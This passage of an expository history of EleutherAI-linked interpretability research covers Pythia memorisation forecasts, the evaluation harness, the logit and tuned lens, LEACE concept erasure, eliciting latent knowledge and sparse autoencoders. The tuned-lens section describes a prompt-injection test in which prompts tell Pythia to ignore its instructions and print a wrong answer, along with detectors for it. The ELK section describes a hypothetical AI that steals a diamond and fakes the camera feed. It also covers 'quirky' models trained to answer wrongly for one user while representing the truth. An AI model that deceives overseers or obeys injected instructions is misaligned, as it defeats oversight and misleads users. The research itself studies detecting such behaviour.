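The two larger models became much better at multiplying common numbers than rare ones, while the two smaller models did poorly on nearly everything. Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000 and say the pattern was absent before then. Their figures suggest a more gradual change, since the gap already exceeded 29 points at step 39,000 in both larger models.

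The experiment also does not establish that frequency causes the gap, because common numbers tend to be small or round, and 10 times 7 is easier than 83 times 7 for anyone. The team could have retrained a model with some numbers made rarer, as they did with pronouns, but did not. On trivia questions they found a similar pattern, with accuracy rising during training mainly in the larger models.

### Forecasting what a large model will memorise

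Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) studied memorisation in a companion paper, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They asked whether an engineer about to train an expensive model on data that includes something private could use a cheap trial run to predict which specific passages the full model would memorise. They tried two kinds of trial run, smaller models trained to completion and partly trained versions of the large model.

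They judged the forecasts by precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages memorised in the trial that the full 12-billion-parameter model also memorised. Recall is the share of the full model's memorised passages that the trial also memorised. Recall matters more here, because a missed passage means the engineer completes the whole run and ends up with a model that leaks. The costs in the table use their approximation that computing is proportional to parameters times tokens.

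| Trial run | Cost, as a share of the full run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million model, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4-billion model, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9-billion model, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12-billion model, stopped early | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12-billion model, stopped later | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12-billion model, nearly finished | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

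A trial that uses an eighth of the compute of the full run therefore misses almost half of what the engineer is worried about. An early draft of the paper reported higher recall for unfinished models because of a bug in the analysis code. The team had circulated drafts on EleutherAI's Discord server, and they thank three readers for finding errors in the results, possibly including this one.

In the 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues write that this study found unfinished models to be better predictors than finished smaller ones, but the table does not support that. The finished 6.9-billion-parameter model caught more than the unfinished 12-billion-parameter one, with 58% of the compute.

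They still regard the forecasting problem as unsolved. Lesci and colleagues found that the 410-million-parameter model predicts the 12-billion-parameter one well, but their result covers how much models memorise on average from each part of training, not whether a model will memorise a particular medical record. There are some newer signs of progress. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's loss separates passages it will memorise from the rest much earlier than the 2023 study had suggested, with the widest separation about halfway through training. By step 10,000, Pythia could already reproduce over 80% of the text it would end up memorising, almost twice as much as for comparison passages.

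### The evaluation harness

The scores in the Pythia paper came from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that EleutherAI's members had been developing since about 2021. It runs a chosen benchmark on a chosen model and reports a score. This matters because small choices in how to run a benchmark can change the score more than the choice of model does.

Most of the difficulty in evaluating language models comes from judging their answers. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that a correct answer can take many forms, and that the best automatic judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions. A program compares the probabilities the model assigns to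 the options and takes the most probable one as the model's answer.

MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, labels its answers A to D, and the recommended scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the four letters. EleutherAI's members tried comparing the probabilities of the full answers instead, so that the model had to favour "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk", for example, over the other answers, rather than "C" over "A". In their 2023 retrospective, they wrote that this raised scores by about as much as going from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion.

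The retrospective gives no figures or model names for this, but the 2024 paper includes a comparison on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Scoring the full answer | Scoring the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
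| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The older models scored higher with full answers, but the two Mistral models scored much higher with letters. If GPT-NeoX-20B's score comes from one paper and Mistral's from another, the difference may therefore reflect the methods used. On an easier set of science questions, GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% with full answers and 26.5% with letters, because it had not learned the letter format. Biderman and colleagues say that if letters had been the custom in 2020, EleutherAI might have decided that the Pile was garbage and spent months looking for the problem.

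The harness's developers supply a default method for each benchmark, usually the one used by people who train large models, and let users change it in a short configuration file. Researchers can report the task name and software version so that others can repeat the test exactly. The developers say that this has become a de facto standard. Users of the harness choose which benchmarks to run, while other tools, such as Stanford's HELM, prescribe them.

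The harness also reports a margin of error by default. For a model that gets a fraction p of n questions right, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

HumanEval, a popular programming test, has 164 problems, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and developers often announce improvements smaller than that.

One drawback of standard software is that developers can tailor their models to it. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used the harness, and some developers trained their models to match the separator tokens in its prompts instead of making the models better. The harness is also less useful for closed models, since many companies do not give outsiders the probabilities needed for multiple-choice scoring. The 2024 paper concentrates on multiple-choice tests, which its authors knew best, but companies and researchers now care at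 least as much about what a model can do over many steps with tools.

### Newer suites and the limits of small models

Researchers still regularly use Pythia to study training. Huang and colleagues chose it for their RLHF experiments, other groups have trained sparse autoencoders on it, and the memorisation studies from 2025 and 2026 depend on the known order of its training data. These researchers benefit from the Pile and Pythia teams having already done the most resource-intensive work. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), for instance, starts from EleutherAI's published list of every passage the models had memorised.

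Newer model families share some of Pythia's features. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit different kinds of text, recommends that its users train on the same data in the same order. The Allen Institute's Olmo models come with checkpoints and training data and are much more capable than Pythia, but they come in fewer sizes. Hubble is a suite made for studying memorisation, and its first results support the view that a model usually has to be trained on a passage many times before it can reproduce it.

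Findings on Pythia may not apply to current models, partly because the largest Pythia is little more than a hundredth the size of the largest open-weight models. It scores only 31.8% on ARC-Challenge with no examples in the prompt. Researchers cannot use it to study abilities it lacks, such as carrying out a long plan.

The fixed amount of training text also complicates comparisons between model sizes. All the models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 25 tokens per parameter for the largest and about 4,300 for the smallest, while the Chinchilla rule recommends 20. A pattern that first appears at 2.8 billion parameters, like the arithmetic gap, might appear at another size if the models had trained on a different amount of text. Lesci and colleagues also mention earlier work showing that the 70- and 160-million-parameter models suffered from unstable training, and *Recite, Reconstruct,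 Recollect* leaves out the 160-million model because its memorised passages look so unlike the others'.

According to the position paper, researchers who followed particular circuits (groups of model parts that together do one job) across Pythia's sizes and checkpoints found that the overall method stayed the same while the individual neurons involved kept changing. A claim about how models solve a task may therefore generalise even though a claim about one neuron will not. Other groups have found circuits that change with the random starting weights, so even claims about the method need checking in each model.

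Unlike all the main chatbots, Pythia also had no training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Biderman and colleagues argue that such training does not erase what a model learned from raw text. They cite work in which social biases from the original training survived fine-tuning, and other work in which a little further training on harmless data undid a model's safety training. If they are right, questions about raw training still matter for finished products, though researchers have to test each answer on a model that has had both kinds of training.

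## Reading and editing a model's internal states: the tuned lens and concept erasure

Pythia's checkpoints let researchers follow a model through its training. A related project followed individual predictions through the layers of a trained model. In its plans for alignment research, EleutherAI listed the two together as "interpreting-across-time" and "interpreting-across-depth". The second project improved a method that a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020.

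### The logit lens

The last step of a GPT-style model multiplies the activation after the final layer by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist also applied this step to the activations after earlier layers, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. He called this method the logit lens.

The first test used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but grammatical. After "model with 175", one early guess was "million", the last layer's top guess was a comma, and the correct word was "billion". The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, but in most cases the choices had narrowed sharply by the middle of the network. One exception was a repeat of the word "plasma", which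 became the top guess only in the last few layers.

The logit lens works because each layer adds a change to the activation instead of computing a new one, so the numbers tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer, though nothing guarantees this. Nostalgebraist noted that a network could rotate its activation at every layer and still make exactly the same predictions, but the logit lens would then give nonsense.

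In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens produced little useful output on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported the same problem with BLOOM and the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half the layers of those two models, the lens's top prediction was often just the last token the model had read.

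They also found that the logit lens is biased. Over a large amount of text, an unbiased reading of a middle layer should give each token about the same average probability as the final layer does. In the larger GPT-Neo model, the two sets of averages differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the same measure between the final predictions of a small Pythia model and the largest one was only 0.0068 bits. So when a model's prediction seems to change from one layer to the next, part of the change may come from the logit lens.

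### One learned correction per layer

Write h for the activation after layer ℓ, LN for the rescaling before the output step, and U for the output matrix. The model's real scores are

LN(h + everything the later layers add) · U,

and the logit lens assumes that the later layers add nothing:

logit lens(h) = LN(h) · U.

This goes wrong if the later layers add roughly the same thing whatever the text is. Belrose and colleagues therefore put a learned constant, b, in place of zero. The numbers in an activation also change their meaning with depth. In Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, for example, two of them start to vary enormously around layer 4 and swamp the rest. A learned matrix A converts the activation into the form that the output step expects:

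tuned lens(h) = LN(A h + b) · U.

Each layer has its own A and b, together called its translator. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained the translators to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. They did not use the correct next token as the training target, because a translator could then have learned things about language that the model had not. The translators are also fairly small. For the largest GPT-2, A would have 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, whereas a new output matrix for each layer would have about 80 million entries per layer.

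Suppose a model has three layers, activations of two numbers, and a vocabulary of "billion" and "million". In the last layer, the first number is the score for "billion" and the second is the score for "million", but the first two layers store them in the opposite order. Suppose also that the translator has learned to swap them back.

| Layer | Activation | "Billion", logit lens | "Billion", tuned lens |
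|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.2) | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 95% | 95% |

The logit lens suggests that the model's top prediction was "million" at first and then abruptly switched to "billion". With the tuned lens, the probability of "billion" rises steadily. At layer 2, the KL divergence from the final prediction is about 1.1 with the logit lens and 0.17 with the tuned lens.

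The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family the researchers tried, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Translators trained on Meta's LLaMA also worked on Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On dialogue, they did as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself.

The tuned lens could read an activation well by using patterns that the model itself ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in an activation that most affected the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's own activation by fixing it at its average value. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

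The researchers also tested whether the tuned lens could help detect attacks on a model. On nine sets of questions, they added a message telling Pythia to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. A program trained only on the lens's layer-by-layer predictions for normal prompts then had to pick out the attacked ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 1.00 on five of the nine sets, and the same program using the logit lens mostly did worse. But a simpler check, which only measured how unusual the middle layer's activation was, also scored 1.00 on those five, did better than the tuned lens on two others, and did clearly worse on one.

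Another experiment used Pythia's checkpoints. Questions whose answers settled in later layers also tended to be those whose answers settled later in training. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and was higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of them.

### A stalled project and its later use

Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman developed the tuned lens in early 2022, according to EleutherAI's 2023 retrospective. The project stalled when Ostrovsky, who led it, left to start a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose had become involved with EleutherAI after a friend told her about the research in its public interpreting-across-time channel. She took over the lens, at first only to finish it, and the paper came out in March 2023.

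Researchers still use both the logit lens and the tuned lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens decoded the middle layers with 5 to 8% accuracy, while a learned linear lens reached 30 to 36% and detected one computation six layers earlier. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), by contrast, replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens made little difference to the results.

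Belrose and colleagues thought the tuned lens would probably work on other kinds of data as well as text, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *LatentLens* (2026) applied it to the parts of an activation that represent images in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also reports slightly worse readings on most of six language models, but its translators seem to have left out the mixing between numbers that the matrix A provides, so this is a weak test of the original method.

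With either lens, being able to decode something from an activation does not establish that the model uses it later, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out about the logit lens. In the tuned lens, each translator is also trained only to match the final prediction, so it could learn to jump from an early clue to the likely answer, and a researcher would then miss the steps in between.

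The newer Jacobian lens avoids that training. According to *jacobian-lens*, the code published with it, the method replaces A with the average derivative of the final activation with respect to the earlier one, which estimates how a small change in the earlier activation affects the final one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey for which Biderman was a senior adviser, gives each of the three lenses its own section.

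### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing what changes. *LEACE*, or least-squares concept erasure (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere, presents a way to remove the information while changing the model's internal states as little as possible.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and adds a constant. An activation "linearly guards" a distinction, such as the one between nouns and verbs, if no linear classifier can get a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same output. This must hold for every convex loss function, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

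The team proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when all the classes have the same average activation. Because the classifier is linear, its average output for nouns equals its output for the average noun activation. With a convex loss, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average output. So if nouns and verbs have the same average activation, the classifier's average output is the same for both, and it can't beat a constant. If the averages differ, giving a constant classifier a small weight along the difference lowers its loss.

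Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For two classes it comes to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] ÷ [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall average, δ the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Say μ is zero, δ = (2, 0), and both numbers have variance 2 and covariance 1. The formula then turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂), so the activation (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). Simply deleting the first number would give (0, 2). LEACE replaces it with the best linear estimate from the second number, which carries no linear information about the class. The average squared change is 1.5 instead of 2.

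The team tested this on short biographies represented by BERT, an older Google language model. After LEACE, a linear classifier could do no better than guess the person's gender. The accuracy of another classifier, which predicted profession, fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often it recognised a profession dropped from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

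They then erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because an edit at one layer changes the input to the next. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, and the loss of a program that predicts tokens only from how common each one is.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | Token frequency only |
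|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

The team took this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on parts of speech. This is at least partly right, since random removal did almost nothing. But the largest Pythia ended up worse than a program that ignores context, which suggests that the edits also damaged processing unrelated to grammar. An older method, SAL, did more damage, with a loss of 4.69 on the same model.

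### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and later layers of a network are nonlinear. The team suspected that no method could block every nonlinear classifier without ruining the activation, unless the researcher knew in detail how the data was generated. They also left open whether a model trained under a linear erasure constraint would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

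The guarantee does not cover even every linear classifier. Suppose an activation is a single number that is always 0 for verbs, while for nouns it is −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way does no better than one that ignores the activation. But labeling everything below −0.5 a noun is right 87.5% of the time if nouns and verbs are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the averages are equal.

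The same paper shows that LEACE equalises averages over the whole dataset but not within each group. Men and women could differ in one direction among nurses and in the opposite direction among surgeons, and the differences would cancel out overall. A profession classifier could still treat men and women differently, which may partly explain why the gap came back when the LEACE team retrained theirs.

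LEACE remains a standard point of comparison. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses it as the main method for erasing a concept from a whole dataset. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) analyses it alongside a successor, SPLINCE, which adds a condition to protect the information needed for a chosen task.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Belrose also worked on a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted picture looks good to people. One such plan might be to steal the diamond and tamper with the camera. To predict the faked picture, the system must represent the tampering, but people looking at the picture would not learn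 of it. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the system represents.

People can check the reporter's answers only in easy cases. Christiano and colleagues worried about two kinds of reporter that would answer all the easy questions identically. The direct translator reads the answer from the system's representation, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Only the direct translator would report a theft that the camera misses, and the training data do not favor it.

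EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project that started from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues. CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It needs almost no labelled answers, which is an advantage when people can't supply them.

### The quirky models

To test such methods, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers while still representing the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models, six from the Pythia suite, on each of 12 datasets. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On sums, for instance, the model learned to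 accept a result for Bob only if its first digit was one too high, so it would label 31 + 46 = 87 as true.

They then trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on the activations for Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. A probe might have learned to track either the truth or what the model was about to say, and the two differ only for Bob. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. For each probe, Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where it did nearly as well on Alice's questions as it did at its best layer, a choice that requires no knowledge of Bob.

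Their main test was harder. They trained the probes only on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter, because people could supply reliable labels only for easy questions. They measured success as the share of the gap between Bob and Alice that the probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − Bob's) ÷ (Alice's − Bob's).

The best probe scored 0.79, Bob 0.53 and Alice 0.87, which makes about 75%.

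| Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on a statement and its negation | 75% |
| Difference between the averages for true and false | 69% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

When probes did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89%. CCS did worse than ordinary supervised probes, and much worse when it could use all the unlabelled questions, which was supposed to be its advantage. However, it rarely followed Bob. A separate detector, which learned the normal pattern of probe outputs from Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

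These results are encouraging, but they come from a favourable case. The models had presumably learned most of the facts before they were trained to imitate Bob, and light fine-tuning could leave that knowledge in place. Varying the wording of the prompts cut the average share recovered on Mistral 7B, one of the eight models, from 63% to 41%. Christiano and colleagues also wanted a training method for which nobody could construct a counterexample, but a good average on 12 datasets is a much weaker standard.

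Later researchers mostly cite the work as evidence that a model's activations can contain a right answer when its output is wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites it this way but uses a different method, training the model to report what it has represented. *MechELK* (2026) lists the quirky models among its benchmarks but describes them as 1,200 factual questions. That does not match the original datasets, so its scores are probably not comparable with the original results.

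In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word with the logit lens and with sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using a large learned set of directions. They also recovered it with methods that didn't use the model's internal states.

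## Sparse autoencoders: one method passed between the groups, 2022 to 2026

Cywiński and colleagues recovered their secret word with sparse autoencoders. Three researchers at Conjecture tried the method in 2022, volunteers on EleutherAI's server tested it on Pythia models, and Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to commercial models. In 2025 two EleutherAI researchers published one of the most damaging findings about it. The method's history is unusually well documented, in papers, forum posts and acknowledgements that record much of who learned what from whom. This makes it a good case for judging how far these groups influenced one another.

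### Superposition and the autoencoder

Conjecture's polytope researchers had started from superposition, the hypothesis that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A network can tolerate the overlap if its features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Anthropic researchers set out this account in 2022 and proposed dictionary learning as one way to undo superposition. Dictionary learning looks for a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that every activation is a sum of just a few of them. Neuroscientists had used the same idea in the 1990s to model the visual cortex.

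A sparse autoencoder is a simple way to learn such a dictionary. It is a network with a single hidden layer, usually wider than the activation it reads. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths c, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them. In the simplest version, the encoder and decoder share one matrix M, whose rows are the feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

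x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the strength of each active feature, and α sets its weight. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller. Training needs a large collection of activations but no labels.

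In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), with b = 0 and α = 0.1.

| True features | Activation x | Strengths found, c | Reconstruction x̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ at strength 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| f₃ at strength 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
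| f₁ and f₃, both at strength 2 | (0.8, −1.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.8) | (0.32, −0.64) | 1.15 + 0.16 = 1.31 |

In the first two rows, ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation exactly from a dictionary with more features than dimensions. In the last row, the two active features partly cancel each other. The autoencoder picks the right pair but gives each a strength of 0.8 instead of 2. With hundreds of dimensions and few active features, overlaps are usually much smaller.

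### Conjecture's report of December 2022

Low loss does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the features the network uses. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, tested this on artificial activations. The researchers invented twice as many feature directions as there were dimensions and added a few of them together at random to make each activation. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. They trained an autoencoder on these activations and compared its dictionary with the invented directions.

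For each true feature, they found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average of these best matches is the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. They were slightly surprised that it stayed close to 1 when the penalty varied by almost a factor of ten and the dictionary was up to eight times too large. With too small a penalty, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations well but learned the wrong features.

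The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the Conjecture team used artificial data to look for signs of a good dictionary that don't require knowing them. Some features never fired once the dictionary was too large. The loss plateaued while the sparsity penalty was about right. Because there was "only one way to be right", as the team put it, two dictionaries trained from different starting points agreed most when both had recovered the true features.

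They then applied the method to a six-layer language model they had trained on the Wikipedia part of the Pile, and none of the three signs behaved as before. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, the loss had no clear plateau, and dictionaries of different sizes had few features in common. They offered very tentative evidence that the model held over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. If so, extracting the features of a large model might take more compute than training it. They wrote that models built without superposition were starting to look more attractive.

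In a later comment on the report, Sharkey regretted giving the figure of 100,000, which people had taken more seriously than he intended. He suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. He also called it "pretty silly" to have divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, which made good settings harder to find. Logan Smith, who later worked on the method with him, had spotted this problem with the penalty.

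Conjecture had announced a few weeks earlier that it would publish rougher work sooner, and this report resulted from that policy. Sharkey thought the policy had been right, because two other teams were able to build on the result in parallel. But Conjecture published the findings without the code.

### From a replication to a paper on Pythia

In April 2023, Sharkey posted slides under the title *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*. He said that the team had had little time for the project, but that results on very small language models now looked better. By the middle of the year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had all left Conjecture.

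In June, the post *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment on artificial data and published the code, because the original code was proprietary. Sharkey answered the replicators' questions. They were preparing for MATS, the alignment training programme whose London cohort Conjecture had hosted, and planned to try the method on larger models and have a language model judge whether the features made sense.

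The project became a paper in September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). They studied Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters, using text from the Pile, and mostly decomposed the running activation that passes from layer to layer. One autoencoder training run took under an hour on a single GPU.

They needed a way to judge thousands of features. OpenAI researchers had published one for neurons a few months earlier, and Cunningham and colleagues adapted it:

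1. Record how strongly a feature fires on each token of 50,000 short passages.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the passages where it fires most, with the strengths marked, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give GPT-3.5 only the explanation and ten other passages, half of them strong examples and half random, and ask it to predict the strengths.
4. Use the correlation between predicted and real strengths as the feature's score.

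The team published the results for the first five features in one dictionary. The features are in arbitrary order, so the team did not choose these five for their good results.

| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
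| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These scores average about 0.3, so "highly interpretable" in the paper's title is relative to the alternatives. Sparse autoencoder features scored much higher than single neurons, random directions or directions from two older statistical methods. The advantage was largest in the early layers. By layer 4 of the small model, one of the older methods did about as well, and in the last layer the advantage almost disappeared. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the scoring, because late features may be easiest to understand by their effects on the next token, and the scoring didn't give GPT-4 information about those effects.

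They also checked that the features affected the model's behaviour. In one test, the model completes "Alice gave a snack to" with the name of the other person in the story. They ran the model on a version with a different name, then copied chosen feature strengths from that run into the original one:

x′ = x + Σ (new strength − old strength) · f,

summed over the chosen features. With dictionary features, they could move the model's answer a given distance towards the new name with fewer changes than the older method, principal component analysis, needed. Dictionaries trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. Another feature fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next.

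The autoencoder lost a lot of information, though. When the team replaced one layer's activations in the 70-million-parameter model with the reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. The method also worked poorly on the feed-forward parts of the network, where many features never fired.

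In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues reported that reconstruction got smoothly worse as they raised the sparsity penalty, without the plateau that Conjecture had seen in artificial data. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up an activation.

### How much credit does EleutherAI deserve?

EleutherAI lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* among its own papers. Biderman mentioned the paper on LessWrong while describing a recommended Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. The paper was one of three recent works that she and Belrose had discussed with the funder. Another commenter objected, having thought that people at Apollo Research did most of the work, and pointed out that the acknowledgements thank EleutherAI for computing in much the same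 way as they thank OpenAI for access to its models.

Biderman replied that Hoagy Cunningham had opened a thread in June in EleutherAI's channel for community research projects, and that the work had moved there. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, which any volunteer on a project it organises may do. The server now had a channel for follow-up work, with over half a dozen people in it.

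The paper's title page supports her on the people, since Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Smith (listed as Logan Riggs) give EleutherAI as an affiliation and only Sharkey gives Apollo. CoreWeave supplied the computing through EleutherAI, which had also made the models and the text. MATS has a claim to credit too, since Cunningham listed it and thanked it for its help. Sharkey supervised the project, and the idea came from his work at Conjecture. The first replication was already public on 2 June, so the project probably began before its thread on the server. EleutherAI is better described as the project's host than as its originator. The listed affiliations make its share look larger because volunteers can sign as EleutherAI without being employed there.

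The order of the authors also changed. Robert Huben, who gave no affiliation, comes first in the peer-reviewed version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

### Anthropic's parallel paper

About three weeks after the Cunningham paper appeared, Anthropic published its results with the same method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). One of Cunningham's co-authors, evidently Huben, compared the two in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

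| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | A one-layer model of their own |
| Source of text | The Pile | The Pile |
| Activations studied | Mostly the running activation | Feed-forward part, 512 neurons |
| Activations used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
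| Features that stopped firing | Left alone | Reset during training |

Anthropic had a much simpler language model but far more data, and its researchers thought the extra data made features sharper. They also compared dictionaries of different sizes. In a dictionary of 512 features, one fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, it split into three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that there may be no correct number of features to find.

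They also tested the alternative that had begun to attract Conjecture, a model built without superposition. They trained models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, and individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explained this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can identify the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always has two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, and researchers who want to separate the features have to do it afterwards.

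Bricken and colleagues call Cunningham's work a parallel investigation, prompted by Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition. They also credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches. Huben thought both teams had followed Conjecture's report, though he did not know how directly Anthropic had.

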